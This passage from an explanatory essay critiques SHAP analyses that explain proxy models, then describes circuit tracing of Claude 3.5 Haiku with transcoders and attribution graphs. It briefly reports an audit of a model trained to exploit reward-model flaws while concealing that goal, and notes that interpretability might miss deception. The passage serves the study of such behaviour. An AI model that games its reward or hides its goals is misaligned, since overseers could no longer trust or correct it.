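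Chowdhury and Al Imtihan don't report how often the two models disagree, but their results give a range. Of 51,535 test flows, the ensemble misclassified 2,398 and the random forest about 2,430. With only two classes, the models disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. They therefore disagree on between 32 flows, if their errors overlap as much as possible, and 4,828 (9.4%), if the errors don't overlap at all. The researchers had both sets of predictions, so they could have reported the exact number.

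The stated reason for not explaining the ensemble is that SHAP values for the meta-learner would rank the nine models instead of the columns. This is true of the meta-learner alone, but an analyst can treat all ten models as one function that takes 67 columns and returns a probability, which is all that KernelSHAP needs. The ensemble takes 63.5 microseconds per flow. Explaining one flow with 2,000 altered copies, each filled in from 100 background flows, would need 200,000 predictions and take about 13 seconds. The 500 flows in the SHAP analysis would take less than two hours. This is fast enough to produce a ranking of columns for publication, though too slow to explain every alert on a busy network.

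Another solution would be to recommend the random forest. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed attacks, was 0.9494 in cross-validation, compared with 0.9499 for the ensemble. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). The forest is also more than three times as fast and uses less than half the memory. If an organisation deployed it, the SHAP values would describe the model in use.

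The published values may not even come from the random forest. The most important column is the source's time-to-live, a counter that routers lower each time they forward a packet. Its average absolute SHAP value is 3.71. A random forest classifier normally outputs a probability, so adding a column can't change its output by more than 1, and no Shapley value can exceed 1 either. Values above 3 are common on the log-odds scale, which SHAP software uses by default for XGBoost and LightGBM. Both are among the nine components, and the table's caption doesn't name a model, so the table may describe one of them.

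### A transformer recommended, simpler models explained

*Automated Behavioral Coding to Enhance the Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing* (Pellemans, Salmi and colleagues, 2024) studied chats from a Dutch suicide prevention helpline. Its counsellors use motivational interviewing, a technique that encourages clients to voice their own reasons for change. The researchers trained five models to label messages by type, such as an open question or an affirmation, so that software could give counsellors feedback.

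The best model was BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT. Its F1 score was 0.73 on counsellors' messages and 0.71 on clients' messages. The best conventional model, a support vector machine, scored 0.63 and 0.65.

Pellemans and colleagues' SHAP results apparently don't cover BERTje, though a reader of the abstract would probably assume they do. In the abstract, they report BERTje's scores and then credit "the model's interpretable predictions" with distinguishing several types of message. In the methods section, they write that they used SHAP to interpret "the output of the models", which seems to include BERTje. But in the results section, they refer to an analysis of "the best-performing ML models", and they use "ML models" for the four conventional classifiers and call BERTje a deep learning model.

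The conventional models also had different inputs from BERTje. They received up to 5,850 computed features per message, including word counts and measures of sentiment, whereas BERTje receives tokens. According to SHAP, the number of question marks was a consistently influential feature. BERTje may well use question marks too, but the SHAP analysis doesn't test this, and it can't explain why BERTje correctly labels some messages that the support vector machine gets wrong.

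Pellemans and colleagues argue that the simpler models are useful because they help people understand the language of each type of message. This is a reasonable claim about the data. For example, they found that "on one side" and "on the other side" were typical of counsellors' reflections on a client's mixed feelings. But a counsellor who wants to know why BERTje labelled a particular message as confrontational needs an explanation of BERTje, which LIME or KernelSHAP could provide.

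### Explaining both leading models

When two models perform about equally well, researchers can explain both, as Liu, Bu and colleagues (2026) did in *Development of machine learning-based predictive models for fertility intentions*. They surveyed 276 people with Crohn's disease, a chronic bowel disease, and compared eight models that predict whether patients intend to have children. A small neural network had the highest AUC, at 0.718, followed by XGBoost at 0.710.

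The difference is far too small to establish which model is better. The paper reports a test set of 55 patients, but all its test accuracies are multiples of 1/82, so the set probably had 82. With that many patients, the margin of error for an AUC of 0.72 is about ±0.12, by a standard approximation.

The two models had different top predictors:

| Rank | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marital status | Marital status |
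| 2 | Family support | Number of children the patient realistically expects |
| 3 | Age | Support from people other than family and friends |

The abstract lists marital status, the expected number of children and family support as the most influential predictors, but these are not the top three in either model. The expected number of children also nearly restates the outcome, since none of the 20 patients who expected no children said they intended to have any.

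Liu and colleagues chose the neural network for its AUC, and they chose XGBoost because its top predictors matched those of a separate logistic regression. They present this match as validation. But because they selected XGBoost for agreeing with the regression, the agreement isn't independent evidence for the regression's results.

### Explaining the whole ensemble

In *A leakage-aware and interpretable machine learning framework for ovarian cancer prediction*, Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi (2026) explained the model they recommend, unlike CyberShield's developers. Their ensemble includes AdaBoost, which adds up many simple trees, and k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a woman according to the most similar women in the training data. A logistic regression meta-learner combines their predictions. They applied a model-agnostic SHAP explainer to the complete ensemble, using 50 background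 cases, and explained its predictions for 200 test cases.

The ensemble was right for 76.4% of the women in the test set, compared with 74.5% for AdaBoost using the same 20 columns. Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi acknowledge that the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.50). They could have recommended AdaBoost and explained it just as directly.

Explaining the recommended model can reveal a problem with using it. Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi describe the column with the highest SHAP values as a response to a screening questionnaire, but a table in their paper defines it as a personal history of ovarian or related cancer before the woman's entry into the questionnaire analysis. They classify the column as safe because the reported cancer came before the questionnaire, but they would also need to show that the questionnaire came before the trial's diagnosis. If some women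 completed the questionnaire after the trial had diagnosed their cancer, the column would contain the answer that the model is supposed to predict.

Even this study doesn't name the model behind one of its explanations, a list of "built-in" feature importances. K-nearest neighbours has no such importances, so the list must describe another model, such as AdaBoost.

### When component explanations combine

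Some ensembles allow an analyst to explain each component separately and then combine the results. Suppose the final output is $f=0.7f_1+0.3f_2$. Let $v_1(S)$ and $v_2(S)$ be the components' outputs when only the inputs in $S$ are present. If the analyst fills in absent inputs from the same background rows for both components, the ensemble's output for $S$ is

$$v(S)=0.7\,v_1(S)+0.3\,v_2(S)$$

Adding input $i$ changes this output by

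$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=0.7\,[v_1(S\cup\{i\})-v_1(S)]+0.3\,[v_2(S\cup\{i\})-v_2(S)]$$

Averaging over the orders of adding inputs, which are the same for every model, leaves the weights unchanged:

$$\phi_i=0.7\,\phi_i^{(1)}+0.3\,\phi_i^{(2)}$$

The components must also use the same scale, either probabilities or log odds, and the analyst must combine their values for each case before taking absolute values and averaging them for a bar chart. If an input has a value of 0.3 in $f_1$ and −0.7 in $f_2$, its contributions to the ensemble are 0.21 and −0.21, which cancel out. Adding their absolute values instead would give the input an importance of 0.42.

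Bi, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of maize kernel varieties based on interpretable ensemble algorithms*, applied this rule to an ensemble that uses photographs and measurements of reflected light to distinguish 11 varieties of maize. They computed SHAP values for a logistic regression, a decision tree and a neural network, multiplied them by weights from the meta-learner, and added the results. They don't state what kind of model the meta-learner is, so readers can't check whether the rule applies. The SHAP values may also be on different scales, because Bi and colleagues used a different SHAP explainer for each type of model, and common software gives the values in log odds for a logistic regression but in probabilities for a decision tree.

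The rule does not hold for a nonlinear meta-learner. Suppose a random forest uses two columns, A and B, and the meta-learner outputs 0.9 if the forest's probability is above 0.65 and 0.1 otherwise. Suppose also that the other components stay constant and that absent values come from a single reference row.

| Columns present | Random forest | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| A only | 0.60 | 0.10 |
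| B only | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.90 |

In the random forest, A always adds 0.20 and B always adds 0.10, so these are their Shapley values. In the ensemble, whichever column is added first contributes nothing and the second contributes 0.80, so each column's Shapley value is 0.40, the average over the two orders. A is therefore twice as important as B in the forest's explanation, but the two are equally important to the ensemble. Multiplying the forest's values by a fixed weight can't correct this, because A's value would still be twice B's.

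CyberShield's meta-learner is made of trees, which make decisions using thresholds. So even a fixed weighted sum of the SHAP values for all nine components would generally not equal the ensemble's SHAP values.

The meta-learner in the ovarian cancer study, a logistic regression, is an intermediate case. It computes log odds as a weighted sum of the components' outputs, so the rule holds for the log odds. The rule doesn't hold for the final probability, because the effect of a contribution depends on the starting probability. An increase of 1 in the log odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises one of 88% only to 95%.

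### Whether different models give the same explanation

Explaining a proxy would be less of a problem if all accurate models relied on the same inputs. *Does Lifestyle Information Improve Hypertension Prediction?* (Benymon, 2026) provides some evidence on this. It trained five types of model on survey and examination data from 8,024 American adults: logistic regression, random forest, gradient boosting, bagged decision trees and XGBoost. With 19 columns of demographic and body measurements, all five had almost the same AUC on held-out people, between 0.804 and 0.810.

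Benymon ranked the columns by SHAP importance in each model and compared every pair of rankings. The average rank correlation was 0.873, where 1 means identical order. The overlap between the models' ten highest-ranked columns was equivalent to about nine shared columns, while random rankings of 19 columns would share about five.

Adding 17 columns on exercise, alcohol, smoking and sleep reduced the average correlation to 0.806. Much of this apparent decline in agreement came from adding columns of little importance, whose exact order varies easily between models. On the original 19 columns alone, the correlation was still 0.863. Benymon then shuffled the lifestyle data among participants, which removed their connection with blood pressure, and retrained the models. The correlation over all 36 columns was again low, at 0.776. Studies that compare agreement should therefore use the same columns.

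Agreement rose to an average correlation of 0.903 when Benymon added up the importance of the columns in each of six domains. Every model ranked demographic and socioeconomic information first and body measurements second.

This is encouraging, but hypertension is an easy case. Age alone gave an AUC of 0.775 to 0.780, so any accurate model is likely to rank age highly. Four of the five model types are built from decision trees, and none is a neural network. The rankings also average over 300 people, so they don't show whether the models would give the same explanation for one patient.

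In *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, Lin and Fukuyama (2026) looked at individual explanations too. They simulated 1,500 cases in three classes, with ten inputs, two of which largely determined the class. A decision tree classified 89% of the test cases correctly, XGBoost 94% and a neural network 96%. The same two inputs had the highest average SHAP values in all three models.

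The explanations of individual cases formed four large clusters for the decision tree, XGBoost and the neural network. Only the decision tree's explanations also formed many small clusters, each corresponding to a leaf of the tree. Lin and Fukuyama conclude that how to interpret SHAP values depends on the model. An analyst who used the decision tree as a proxy for the neural network would identify the right inputs overall, but could mistake the small clusters for real subgroups of cases.

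### What agreement can support

If several types of model reach similar accuracy and rank the same columns highest, those columns probably contain useful information about the outcome in that dataset. The evidence is stronger when the models work differently, because a shared ranking is then less likely to result from a quirk of one algorithm.

Chowdhury and Al Imtihan treat agreement between explanation methods as evidence of what the ensemble relies on, because time-to-live and two other columns were among the top five for SHAP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. But DeepLIFT and integrated gradients explain the same neural network, so the three methods cover only two models. All the traffic also came from a laboratory. If the simulated attacks happened to have unusual time-to-live values, every model could learn this pattern, and the models' agreement would not be evidence about attacks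 on a real company.

Agreement between proxies is weaker evidence about the target model, which may rely on a correlated column instead. Retraining without a column gives better evidence. If no model can match the target's accuracy without that column, the target must be using it, because a target that ignored the column would itself be a model that reaches that accuracy without it. In practice, researchers can try only some models, so this conclusion is never certain. They should also remove closely related columns together, or the remaining ones will supply the missing information.

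When researchers have the target model, they can test how much it relies on a column of the data by shuffling that column's values among the test cases and measuring how far the model's accuracy falls. This requires no retraining and no proxy model. It measures the column's importance across the whole dataset, so a single decision still needs its own explanation.

### What a report should state

A study that explains a proxy can still be useful if readers know which model it explains. The following information would let them judge how far the explanation applies to the recommended model.

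| What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Which model the explanation describes, in the abstract and in every caption | Many people read only the abstract or see a figure on its own, and will assume that it describes the best model |
| The explained model's performance beside the target's, on the same test cases | A large gap means that the target has learned something the explained model has not |
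| How the two models are related | A component affects the target's output, a surrogate imitates it, and a separately trained proxy shares only the data |
| How often the two models agree on held-out cases | Models with similar accuracy can make different errors |
| Why the target was not explained | Readers can then judge whether the obstacle was real, since a model that TreeSHAP can't handle may still work with KernelSHAP |
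| How much the explanation changes after retraining | Differences between two models mean little if retrained copies of one model differ just as much |
| Whether the conclusion concerns the model or the data | A claim about the model requires tests on that model, while a claim about the data can draw on several |

For continuous outputs, the report should include a measure of agreement, such as the surrogate's $R^2$ in the essay-scoring study. For classifiers, it should give agreement separately for the cases that matter most, which in CyberShield are the flows that trigger an alert. Most flows may be easy for both models, so a high overall figure could hide frequent disagreement on the difficult ones.

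Retraining matters most when there is little data. The neural network and XGBoost in the Crohn's disease study shared only one of their top three predictors. This could reflect a real difference between the models, or retraining the same network from a different random start could change its rankings just as much. Reporting the range of each predictor's rank over, say, 20 retrained copies would help distinguish these explanations.

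Much of this fits in a caption. For CyberShield, the caption could read "SHAP values for the random forest (accuracy 95.28%), one of nine components of the recommended ensemble (95.35%)." Another sentence could give the share of alerts on which the two models agree.

### Reporting guidelines and the right to an explanation

Existing guidelines cover only part of this list. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for studies of clinical prediction models, has a 27-item checklist under which researchers should describe how they built the model, report its performance, and provide enough detail for others to compute its predictions. No item deals specifically with post-hoc explanations, so a study can follow the checklist and still print an unlabelled SHAP plot of another model. Under CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging, researchers should also describe their explanation methods and how they validated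 them.

The law requires more when a model's output leads to a decision about a person. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The article doesn't prescribe SHAP or any other method.

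In case C-203/22 (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU interpreted an older right in the General Data Protection Regulation. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result could be sufficient.

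If a neural network rejects a loan application, the SHAP values of a random forest trained separately as a proxy do not show how the decision was actually made, because they describe a model that was not used to make it.

Chowdhury and Al Imtihan write that their attributions for individual decisions help create an audit trail in line with the AI Act. Blocking a network connection will often fall outside Article 86 of the Act, since it may not significantly affect anyone. But even for an audit, the attributions don't document the ensemble's decision, because they explain the random forest.

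The lender can give the kind of answer the court describes without a proxy. It can change the applicant's income in the data, rerun the neural network, and report the income at which the network would have approved the loan.

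## Claude 3.5 Haiku: tracing internal computation through a replacement model

A lender that reruns its neural network with a different income learns how the output changes, but not which intermediate steps produced the output. A developer with access to a model's weights can look for those steps and alter them. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published two papers on how to do this in language models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model released in October 2024.

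The researchers study Haiku's computation indirectly, through a replacement model that keeps Haiku's attention layers but substitutes more readable parts for its feed-forward layers. They trace how those parts lead to an output, then test the result by intervening on Haiku itself.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

In a feed-forward layer, each number in the expanded vector is a neuron. Collecting the texts that most strongly activate a neuron often fails to explain what it represents, because many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

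Suppose a network has only two numbers to represent three concepts. It could represent A as (1, 0), B as (−0.5, 0.87) and C as (−0.5, −0.87). The first number alone can't distinguish B from C, because it is −0.5 for both. But the dot product of the current pair with each concept's pattern is 1 for the concept that is present and −0.5 for the other two, so the two numbers together identify it. This works only when few concepts occur at once. If all three are present, their patterns sum to zero and none can be identified.

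### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers train to undo superposition. It converts a vector $h$ from inside the target model into a much longer list of numbers $z$, called feature activations, and then rebuilds $h$ from them:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{in}}h+b_{\text{in}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{out}}z+b_{\text{out}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets low values to zero. Training reduces the difference between $\hat h$ and $h$, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive for any one token.

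In the example above, three features would be enough, each with one concept's pattern as its weights. When only A is present, the scores 1, −0.5 and −0.5 become activations of 1, 0 and 0, which rebuild (1, 0) exactly. When A and B are both present, the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The right two features activate, but the autoencoder rebuilds the combined pattern at half strength, leaving a reconstruction error, as real autoencoders also do.

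Their features are also not a unique inventory of what the network represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, reports that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts often share fewer than half of their features. Features can also have gaps. For example, a feature for words that start with S may stay inactive on "short" because a more specific feature for "short" has absorbed part of its role.

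A sparse autoencoder describes a vector at one point in the network, but not the calculation that produced it. A transcoder takes the input of a feed-forward layer and predicts that layer's output, so it can replace the layer. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones:

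$$a^{\ell}=\text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is a token's vector at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the estimate of the feed-forward output. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises

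$$\sum_{\ell}\|\hat y^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\|^2+\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i\tanh\bigl(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\bigr)$$

where $y^{\ell}$ is the true output, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are settings that the researchers choose. The function tanh levels off at 1, so a very active feature costs little more than a moderately active one. The penalty therefore mainly limits how many features are active.

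The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues also trained transcoders for a small research model with 18 layers. The largest of these has 10 million features, with 88 active per token and an error of about 11.5%.

Letting features contribute to many layers makes the computation easier to follow. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features in the first layer.

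Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active and checking which output tokens it promotes. They can test these labels unusually completely for addition, by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found many mistakes in labels based on ordinary text. For example, they had thought one feature represented sums that end in 5, but it detected a number ending in 6 added to one ending in 9. No comparable test exists for a feature labelled "harmful request", so its label could be wrong in ways that nobody has noticed.

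### Building an attribution graph

The simplest way to use the transcoder is to replace every feed-forward output in the model with the transcoder's reconstruction. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy cases by testing only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The 50% figure does not apply to Haiku, whose transcoder has nearly twice the normalised reconstruction error.

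A replacement that fails on half of the test prompts is a poor basis for explaining one particular answer. The researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which is valid for a single prompt, and draw an attribution graph from it:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights, the denominators in its normalisation layers, and all its feed-forward outputs.
2. Replace each feed-forward output with the transcoder's reconstruction plus an error term, which is the difference between the true output and the reconstruction. The local model now matches the original exactly on this prompt.
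3. Hold the recorded attention weights and denominators fixed, as Ali and colleagues do in relevance propagation. The effect of one feature on another's input is now linear.
4. Choose an output token and compute how much each active feature, input token and error term contributes to it and to the features in between.
5. Remove the nodes and connections with little influence on the output.
6. Group features with similar roles by hand into "supernodes", such as all those related to Texas.

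The direct contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ combines all linear routes between them, through residual connections and the fixed attention weights. A feature's input is the sum of these contributions. Suppose a Texas feature receives 3.0 from Dallas features, 0.7 from features for "state", 0.8 from error terms and −0.5 from elsewhere. Its input is 4.0. If its threshold is 1.5, it is active, but without the Dallas features its input would be 1.0 and it would stay inactive.

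To decide what to keep, the software takes the absolute values of the contributions, scales them so that each node's inputs sum to 1, and adds up the strengths of all paths to the output, much as attention rollout does. If Dallas features supply 60% of the input to Texas features, which in turn supply 50% of the input to "say Austin" features, this path has a strength of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. A direct connection supplying another 10% would raise the total influence of Dallas on "say Austin" to 0.40. Because the software uses absolute values, contributions that lower an activation also count as influence.

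Pruning is necessary because even a short prompt can have millions of connections. With the default settings, it reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of connections about 500-fold. The cost is completeness, a score for how much of the input to the important nodes comes from known nodes instead of error terms or pruned ones. For one prompt that asked the 18-layer model to complete an acronym, the trade-off was:

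| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The exact match in step 2 is not evidence that the features explain anything, because a transcoder that always output zero would also match exactly. Its error terms would contain the entire feed-forward output. A more informative measure is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens rather than to error terms. In one example graph, this share was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with transcoders trained separately for each layer.

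### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do so in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. It could also have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data. Both routes give the same answer, so the output alone can't show which one Haiku uses. An attribution method that scores words in the prompt would probably highlight "capital" and "Dallas", but it can't score "Texas", which isn't there.

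Lindsey and colleagues found both an indirect and a direct route to "Austin" in the attribution graph. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. Together, the Texas and capital groups activate features that promote "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to "Austin".

The graph describes the local replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself. They had fixed the groups and their labels before measuring the effects. To inhibit a group, they set its features to a negative multiple of their original values:

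- Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but barely affected the group that promotes capitals. Haiku then named other state capitals.
- Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the group that promotes capitals, and the "say Austin" features with it, but left the Texas features largely unchanged.
- Inhibiting the group that promotes capitals led Haiku to complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

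The researchers then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. On the original prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

Getting Sacramento is much stronger evidence than the ice-bear experiment with AttnLRP, because few disturbances would produce the capital of California by chance. If Haiku had relied only on the direct association between Dallas and Austin, exchanging the states would not have led to Sacramento.

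The experiment doesn't measure how much each route contributes to the normal answer. Inhibition also pushes features to negative values, which they never take normally, and the researchers chose how strongly to activate the replacement features. Replacing Texas with something other than a US state sometimes required stronger activation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these replacements may fit less naturally into the mechanism for this prompt.

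### Addition, rhymes and a hidden goal

For the sum 36 + 59, one path in the graph computes the last digit from the 6 and the 9, while parallel paths estimate the size of the sum. The final layers combine an estimate of about 92 with a last digit of 5 to give 95.

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, Haiku answered 98. The tens digit was still correct, and the 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 is 12, but Haiku answered 91. The experiment supports the separation into paths, but the graph does not predict the exact answer after an intervention.

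Another graph concerned a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Haiku ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before Haiku began the second line. When the researchers inhibited the "rabbit" feature there, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also suppressed the features for both words and activated one for "green" at different tokens. Only the intervention at the line break changed the final word. Lindsey and colleagues interpret this as planning, but they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the relevant features.

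The method can also help audit a model. Other researchers had trained a model to exploit known flaws in reward models, which score answers during training, and penalised it for mentioning this goal. One of the flaws was a preference for poems followed by an extra verse about the poem. Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder for this model and found a feature that represented the flaws. It was active on all 100 short prompts formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, but on only one of them without that formatting. When they inhibited this feature and related ones, the probability that the model would begin the extra verse fell from about 48% to 12%.

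However, Lindsey and colleagues knew about the hidden goal in advance. Their study shows that the method can locate a goal and test its effect on the output, but not how often an auditor would discover one without knowing what to look for. The features also only partly explained some behaviour. For example, the same model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient mostly through connections from ordinary cooking features.

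### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged this themselves, and the prompts weren't a random sample of what people ask Haiku. They describe their published examples as successes, and say that even these cover only a small part of the mechanisms involved.

The largest gap is attention. The graph includes the information that attention moves from one token to another, but it can't explain why the model moved that information, because the attention weights are fixed. For example, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". Earlier research explained this behaviour in small models by showing that certain attention heads find a previous occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. The attribution graph shows only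 that "Sally" in the text promotes "Sally" in the output.

The omission is more serious when attention selects the answer. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. According to the graph, Haiku answered "B" because of a feature active on tokens that follow "(B)". The graph doesn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as correct. The researchers then found three features that seem to mark correct options, and interventions showed that these features affect the answer. They could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

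Error terms can also hide the important steps. In one test, a user asked for malicious software in text with erratic capitalization, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the erratically capitalized tokens were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. Such text is rare in training data, which makes it harder for a transcoder to reconstruct. This is a drawback for safety work because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts.

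In other cases, the answer depends on a feature that stays inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default in its conversations with users, and features for familiar names suppress them. Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are off, but the graph omits them because it includes only active features. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

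Finally, features are often narrower than the concepts analysts want. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Grouping features by hand works around this, but it takes time and depends on the researcher's judgement.

### The proxy fidelity problem

A replacement model that matches the original model's outputs does not necessarily work the same way. Even a transcoder with no reconstruction error on its training data could have learned a different function, and the difference would appear only on unfamiliar inputs.

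In their survey, Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem and ask what evidence would justify applying a claim about the proxy's mechanisms to the target. A proxy may contain features and connections that the target lacks, or lack some that the target has. If a safety team searches a replacement model for a mechanism of deception and finds none, the target may still contain one.

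For example, when each layer had its own transcoder, the Copenhagen prompt activated features for Copenhagen, which activated a feature for Denmark, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other over several layers. The simpler cross-layer graph merges these repeated steps, so it doesn't show the exchange. If Haiku-like models do compute the answer through such an exchange, the cross-layer graph shows the wrong mechanism.

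One remedy is to intervene on the original model, as in the Dallas experiment. Ameisen and colleagues tested this more broadly by switching off features in the original model and measuring the effect on later features. The graphs' predicted influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. But the normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. It is therefore safer to draw conclusions about a few large steps than to predict a long chain of small ones.

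Some intervention results are also less independent of the graph than they seem. To change a cross-layer feature, Lindsey and colleagues hold its effects at chosen values over a range of layers. Within that range, the results match the graph's direct effects by construction. They also keep attention fixed, so the test excludes any effects of changes in attention. In many tests, they try several ranges and report the one with the largest effect. They consider changes in the model's actual output the most important evidence because these restrictions do not determine the output.

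Interventions can support the claim that a mechanism exists, but they are much less useful for showing that one doesn't. A researcher can inhibit the Texas features because the transcoder learned them. If the transcoder has no feature for a mechanism, there is nothing to inhibit. Training another transcoder from a different random initialization might reveal the mechanism, but a second failure to find it would not prove its absence.

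Barez and colleagues propose causal abstraction as a more systematic test. The researcher writes down a simple model of the calculation and checks whether interventions on it have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the target. For the Dallas prompt, the simple model would have two steps:

$$\text{state}=f(\text{city}),\qquad \text{answer}=g(\text{state})$$

An interchange intervention then works as follows:

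1. Run the target on the Dallas prompt and on the Oakland prompt.
2. Take the internal values that supposedly represent the state in the Oakland run and put them in the same place in the Dallas run.
3. Let the target finish its calculation. The simple model predicts "Sacramento".
4. Repeat this with many pairs of cities and count how often the target gives the predicted answer.

If the prediction were right for 90 of 100 pairs, the two-step model would describe most of these cases, and researchers could examine the other ten for shortcuts. The Texas–California exchange resembles a single trial of this test, except that Lindsey and colleagues chose the strength of the new features instead of copying all the values from the Oakland run. Researchers can also train the replacement model to agree with the target under interchange, so that it learns to respond to interventions as the target does.

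More than one explanation can pass such a test. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers explained in 2023 how small networks learn certain algebraic operations, others argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete, and a third group showed in 2025 that both accounts were incomplete. Careful experiments supported each account, and the networks were tiny compared with a commercial language model.

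### Who can repeat the analysis

To trace a model this way, researchers need its weights, the activations from every layer and the ability to change those activations during a run. Anthropic has not published Haiku's weights, so outsiders can inspect the graphs it released but cannot trace new prompts or repeat the interventions. The same is true of other closed models, such as GPT-4, whose weights aren't public even though researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on it.

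People outside Anthropic can apply the method to open models. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, May 2025) announced a free library, *circuit-tracer*, which participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme developed with Decode Research. The library computes and displays attribution graphs, and lets users set features to chosen values to test the effects. It works only with models that already have trained transcoders. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind.

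Training the transcoders takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. A transcoder with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 H100-hours, or 20 days on eight H100s.

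The number of parameters also grows quickly with the size of the target. For a model with $L$ layers, vectors of length $d$ and $e\times d$ features per layer, it is

$$\frac{e\,d^2}{2}\,(L^2+3L)$$

Doubling the depth from 20 to 40 layers multiplies this by about 3.7, and doubling the length of the vectors as well multiplies it by about 15 in total. Laboratories with less computing power can train a separate transcoder for each layer, or even build graphs from raw neurons, but the resulting explanations are longer and less complete.

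Many recent models pose a further difficulty because they use mixtures of experts. Changing a feature in one layer can change which experts the router selects in later layers. When that happens, the feature's own effect is hard to separate from the effect of the new experts.

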